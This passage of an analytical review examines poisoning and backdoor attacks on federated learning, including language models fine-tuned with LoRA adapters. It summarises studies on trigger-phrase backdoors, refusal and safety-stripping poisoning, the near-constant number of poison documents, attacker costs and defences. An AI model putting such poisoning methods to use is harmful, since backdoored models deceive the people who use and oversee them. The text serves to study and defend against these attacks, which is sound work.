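Simple defences removed most of the remaining damage. One was norm-bounding, in which the server shortens any update that exceeds a set length. It kept the accuracy loss below 1 point on all three data sets when up to 1% of clients were malicious. More complex rules, such as Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, did about equally well. In a 5,000-round test of model poisoning with 0.1% of clients malicious, accuracy fell by less than 5 points under norm-bounding and did not fall under the other two rules.

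Limiting how much data each client can contribute also worked well against data poisoning. At a 0.1% malicious share, lowering the limit from 100 times to twice the average cuts the malicious clients' maximum weight from about 9% to 0.2%.

Shejwalkar and colleagues make a good case that label flipping by a tiny share of phones is unlikely to lower overall accuracy much. They limit this conclusion to untargeted attacks and acknowledge that label flipping can plant a backdoor even in a federation with state-of-the-art defences.

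### Cheaper ways to reach more clients

The cost argument is weaker if an attacker can create clients instead of hijacking them. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that operators can keep out fake accounts. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) estimates what happens if they can't, at a cost of about $1 per fake client. With 3,400 honest clients and norm-bounding, the results were:

| Share of clients that are fake | Fake clients | Estimated cost | Accuracy drop (points) |
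|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 179 | $179 | 1.44 |
| 10% | 378 | $378 | 3.72 |
| 20% | 850 | $850 | 7.54 |
| 30% | 1,458 | $1,458 | 17.04 |

At a 20% malicious share, replacing a few of the fake clients with 11 compromised real ones increased the drop to 9.75 points.

These results agree with the claim that small shares of malicious clients do little damage, but they suggest that an attacker could afford a large share in a small federation. Very large federations are still expensive to attack this way. To make up 5% of a federation with a billion honest phones, an attacker would need about 53 million fake clients, and the operator would probably notice them.

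*BadSampler* (2024) also uses a higher limit for data poisoning, apparently treating shares of up to 10% as practical. Its cross-silo federations have 2 to 10 clients, so a single client is at least 10% of the group, and a limit of 0.1% would rule out any malicious client.

An attacker may not need to control any clients. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) considers attackers who put poisoned examples into public or crowdsourced data that honest clients then download. In that case, the cost of hijacking phones is a poor basis for estimating how many clients could be affected.

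### Why a backdoor needs less data

Honest clients can counteract flipped labels with their own correctly labeled data, but they usually have no examples that contain a backdoor's trigger. A toy model shows how much this matters.

Suppose that an ordinary input gives the model evidence $z$ for the right answer, and that a trigger adds evidence $u$ for the attacker's answer. The model gives the attacker's answer with probability

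$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,z-u}}$$

Initially $u=0$. Clean examples don't contain the trigger, so their gradient for $u$ is zero. If a share $q$ of the training examples contains the trigger and the attacker's label, one gradient step with step size $\eta$ raises $u$ by

$$\eta\,q\,(1-p)$$

Until the attacker's answer becomes the more likely one, $1-p$ is at least one half. The backdoor therefore takes over after at most

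$$\frac{2z}{\eta\,q}$$

steps. With $z=4$ and $\eta=0.1$, this is 800 steps if 10% of the data is poisoned and 8,000 if 1% is. In this model, a smaller share delays the backdoor but doesn't prevent it.

The number of steps is inversely proportional to $q$, so the total number of poisoned examples the model has to process is the same at any share, however much clean data is added. For batches of $B$ examples, this total is at most $2zB/\eta$.

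In real networks, however, the trigger and ordinary inputs use many of the same parameters, so training on clean data can weaken a backdoor even if none of that data contains the trigger.

### Rare inputs and the near-constant number

Early work showed that very few malicious clients could be enough to plant a backdoor in a federated model, though mostly when they could alter their updates. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems*, a 2020 survey by Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, describes a 2019 attack by Bhagoji and colleagues in which a single malicious client made the model misclassify one chosen input. The client enlarged its update to offset the averaging of updates across clients. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues consider the attack's practical relevance limited because one wrong answer would hardly affect a service.

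Later attacks covered more inputs. Shejwalkar and colleagues report that Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2020) planted a backdoor in a next-word prediction model, with a success rate above 90% under plain averaging. Wang and colleagues (2020) targeted inputs unlike most of the training data, using either poisoned data or altered updates. Unusual inputs, like triggers, are good targets because few honest clients have examples that contradict the attacker's label.

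In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch in the ordinary, centralised way. The larger models trained on more text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents that trained the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

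The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, though these made up only 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. It didn't work with 100 documents. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They considered a rise of 50 a success, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller data set. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

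This is roughly what the toy model predicts, but it doesn't show that a constant number of malicious clients is enough in FL. All the training was centralised, whereas in FL a malicious client's effect also depends on its weight and on how often it takes part.

The result also doesn't imply that 250 documents would lower a model's accuracy. Souly and colleagues measured perplexity and attack success, and the fine-tuned models behaved normally without the trigger. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. The researchers did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later safety training that chatbots normally receive.

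### Language models fine-tuned by several clients

Training a language model from scratch is too expensive for most federations, so clients usually fine-tune an existing one together. Each client trains a small set of extra parameters, called a LoRA adapter, and the server averages the adapters. Researchers have poisoned this process in several recent studies. The table assumes that clients hold equal amounts of data.

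| Study | Clients with poisoned data | Poisoned fraction | Pooled share | Result under plain averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 1 of 10 | 10% | 1% | Backdoor success under 1% |
| Same | 4 of 10 | 10% | 4% | Backdoor success above 60% |
| Same | 10 of 10 | 2% | 2% | Backdoor success above 70% |
| Same | 10 of 10 | 10% | 10% | Backdoor success 93% to nearly 100% |
| Al Mamun and colleagues | 10% | Up to 100% | Up to 10% | 59% of questions on chosen topics refused |
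| Chen and colleagues | 4 of 10 | 50% | 20% | Average backdoor success 24% to 68%, depending on the model |
| *Safe-FedLLM* | 20% | 100% | 20% | Safe answers to harmful requests fall from 76% to 21% |

Zhao and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models to answer factual questions. A backdoor that failed with one client holding poisoned data usually worked with four, and accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed. In the toy model, increasing the poisoned share from 1% to 4% makes the backdoor take over four times as fast. This could explain why the backdoor's success, measured after a fixed 100 rounds of training, rose sharply.

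How the poison was spread across clients may also have mattered. When 2% of the pooled data was poisoned and spread over all ten clients, the attack success rate was above 70%. When 4% was poisoned and held by four clients, the rate was above 60%. This evidence is weak because the two figures come from separate series and are only lower bounds. But it suggests that in backdoor attacks the number of clients holding poison can matter separately from the total amount, unlike in most of the label-flipping experiments.

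A single client can do much more damage if it poisons more of its data. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) studied attacks that make a model refuse to discuss chosen harmless topics. With 10% of clients malicious, the model refused 58.75% of questions on those topics and less than 10% of questions on others, while its general helpfulness barely changed. When the malicious clients also altered the training objective, refusals on the chosen topics rose only to 66.25%, so data poisoning alone could cause most of the damage.

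The attack needed no hidden trigger. Honest clients had few examples about those topics, and the model could already refuse requests. Both factors probably made refusal easier to spread than a new behaviour would have been.

In *Safe-FedLLM*, where malicious clients trained on harmful conversations, the scores for one 8-billion-parameter model and one pair of data sets were:

| Malicious clients | Answers judged safe | Quality of ordinary answers |
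|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.8% | 2.72 |
| 20% | 20.8% | 3.18 |
| 30% | 14.8% | 3.18 |
| 40% | 7.3% | 3.28 |
| 50% | 7.7% | 3.34 |

Most of the loss of safety occurred at the lowest malicious share tested, so the experiment can't show whether 5% or 10% would have been harmless. Ordinary answers scored slightly better under attack.

Standard defences gave little protection in this experiment. With 30% of clients malicious, between 11% and 21% of answers were safe under seven robust rules, compared with 15% under plain averaging. A detector designed for the task raised the share of safe answers to 77%, but the researchers had first trained it on labelled examples of honest and malicious updates.

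*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested five backdoors on three models. When the aim was to make the model insult the user, the average success rate was 68% for a Llama model, 34% for a Qwen model and 24% for a Mistral model. The malicious clients poisoned half of their data and also multiplied their updates by 1.2, so part of the effect comes from model poisoning.

The malicious updates in this study were often more alike than honest updates, because the attackers shared a goal while honest clients had different data. Two older defences that look for outliers therefore did badly. On average, FLAME removed 16% of malicious clients and 50% of honest ones, and FreqFed removed 23% and 52%. The defence proposed in the study, which looks at how similar clients are to one another, removed 95.5% of malicious clients and 2.3% of honest ones.

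Zhao and colleagues reached a different conclusion about FreqFed. In their experiment, both FreqFed and Krum kept backdoor success close to zero as long as fewer than half of the clients had poisoned data. The clients had IID data, which may have made the poisoned updates easier to spot. Zhao and colleagues call existing defences fundamentally ineffective in their abstract, but their results support this for FreqFed and Krum only when about half or more of the clients have poisoned data.

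Chen and colleagues' results call for some caution. They say that uneven data makes the attack stronger, but in their table its average success rate is 56% on the most uneven data and 66% on IID data. Their test of ordinary text quality also gives a perplexity of about 256,000 under plain averaging. Guessing evenly among Llama 2's 32,000 possible tokens would give a perplexity of 32,000, so something probably went wrong in the training or the measurement.

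Models that combine images and text show a similar pattern. *BadPromptFL* (2025) tested fine-tuning that changes only the model's prompt, with 10% to 40% of clients malicious. In most cases, backdoor success quickly approached 100% once more than 20% of clients were malicious, while accuracy on clean images stayed competitive.

These studies used around ten clients per round and mostly tested cases where at least 10% of clients were malicious. Their results are informative about a group of companies that fine-tune a model together, but not very informative about a system of a billion phones where 0.1% are malicious.

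### Small groups, large clients and rare classes

The realistic limits for phones don't apply in a small consortium, where one malicious client is 10% of a group of ten or 20% of a group of five and takes part in every round.

Shejwalkar and colleagues nevertheless conclude that data poisoning has no effect on cross-silo FL, even under plain averaging. Their experiment used 50 organisations, and the percentages refer to the people who supply data to those organisations, such as a bank's customers. In one version, the poisoned data came from people spread evenly over all 50 organisations, and in another, a few organisations received all of it. Neither version covers a case like one of five hospitals mislabelling its whole archive.

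They also argue that large organisations are unlikely to attack one another, since contracts bind them and professionals maintain their software. This argument is good for deliberate model poisoning but weaker for bad data, because a hospital can follow the contract and still have an archive full of wrong labels after a software error.

If clients have similar data, one bad client in ten usually costs little overall accuracy. The federated experiments with a 10% pooled share mostly lost a point or two at the most. The damage can be much worse if one client holds more than its share of the data. Suppose that one of five hospitals has 50,000 records and the others have 10,000 each. FedAvg gives the large hospital a weight of

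$$\frac{50{,}000}{50{,}000+4\times 10{,}000} \approx 56\%$$

If the large hospital mislabels everything, most of the training labels are wrong even though four of the five clients are honest. Limiting each client's weight would keep those labels from dominating training, but would also waste much of the hospital's data when that data is good.

A client can also hold most of the examples of one class without holding much data overall. Suppose ten hospitals have 100 cases of a rare disease between them, 60 of them at a specialist centre. If the centre labels all its cases as something else, 60% of the disease's cases are mislabelled. The model will probably learn the wrong label for the disease, though its overall accuracy will barely change.

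Similarly, three of the ten clients in the sketch experiment held most of the circles. Uneven classes may also explain why one organisation in five could ruin the Raspberry Pi model.

### One hospital in ten and ten phones in a million

In one example federation, one of ten hospitals is malicious. In another, ten of a million phones are malicious, and the server picks 1,000 phones at random each round.

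| | One hospital in ten | Ten phones in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious client share | 10% | 0.001% |
| Rounds with a malicious client | All | About 1% |
| Weight of a malicious client in such a round, equal data | 10% | 0.1% |
| Same, with five times as much data as each other client | 36% | 0.5% |
| Average malicious weight over all rounds, equal data | 10% | 0.001% |

There are ten times as many malicious phones as malicious hospitals, but their average weight is 10,000 times smaller. If the phones only flip labels, their effect on overall accuracy should be far too small to measure. The malicious hospital might lower accuracy by about a percentage point if its data resembles the other hospitals' data, and by much more if it holds most of the examples of a common class.

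The hospital's chances of planting a backdoor depend heavily on how much of its data it poisons. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, one client in ten had almost no effect when it poisoned a tenth of its data. In Al Mamun and colleagues' experiment, 10% of clients poisoned most or all of their data, and the model behaved as the attackers intended more than half of the time.

In the toy model, the hospital's total weight over 100 rounds adds up to 10 full updates. The phones could eventually succeed too, but they would need about a million rounds to reach the same total, and by then the server would have picked each phone about 1,000 times. In a real network, honest training would probably weaken the backdoor faster than the phones could build it up.

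The near-constant number of poisoned documents needed in centralised training leaves some doubt about this. If each of the ten phones held 25 poisoned documents, they would together hold 250, as many as Souly and colleagues needed. But in centralised training a document's gradient is averaged only with those of the others in its batch, while a phone's update is averaged with those of 999 other phones. None of the experiments described here tests whether a fixed number of poisoned examples still works under that kind of averaging.

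Even ten malicious phones could outnumber the honest ones that hold some extremely rare kind of data. If only fifteen of the million phones contain a certain word and ten of those are malicious, most examples of that word are poisoned. But in 1,000 rounds the server would pick each of those phones only about once, so the model might learn very little about the word from any of them.
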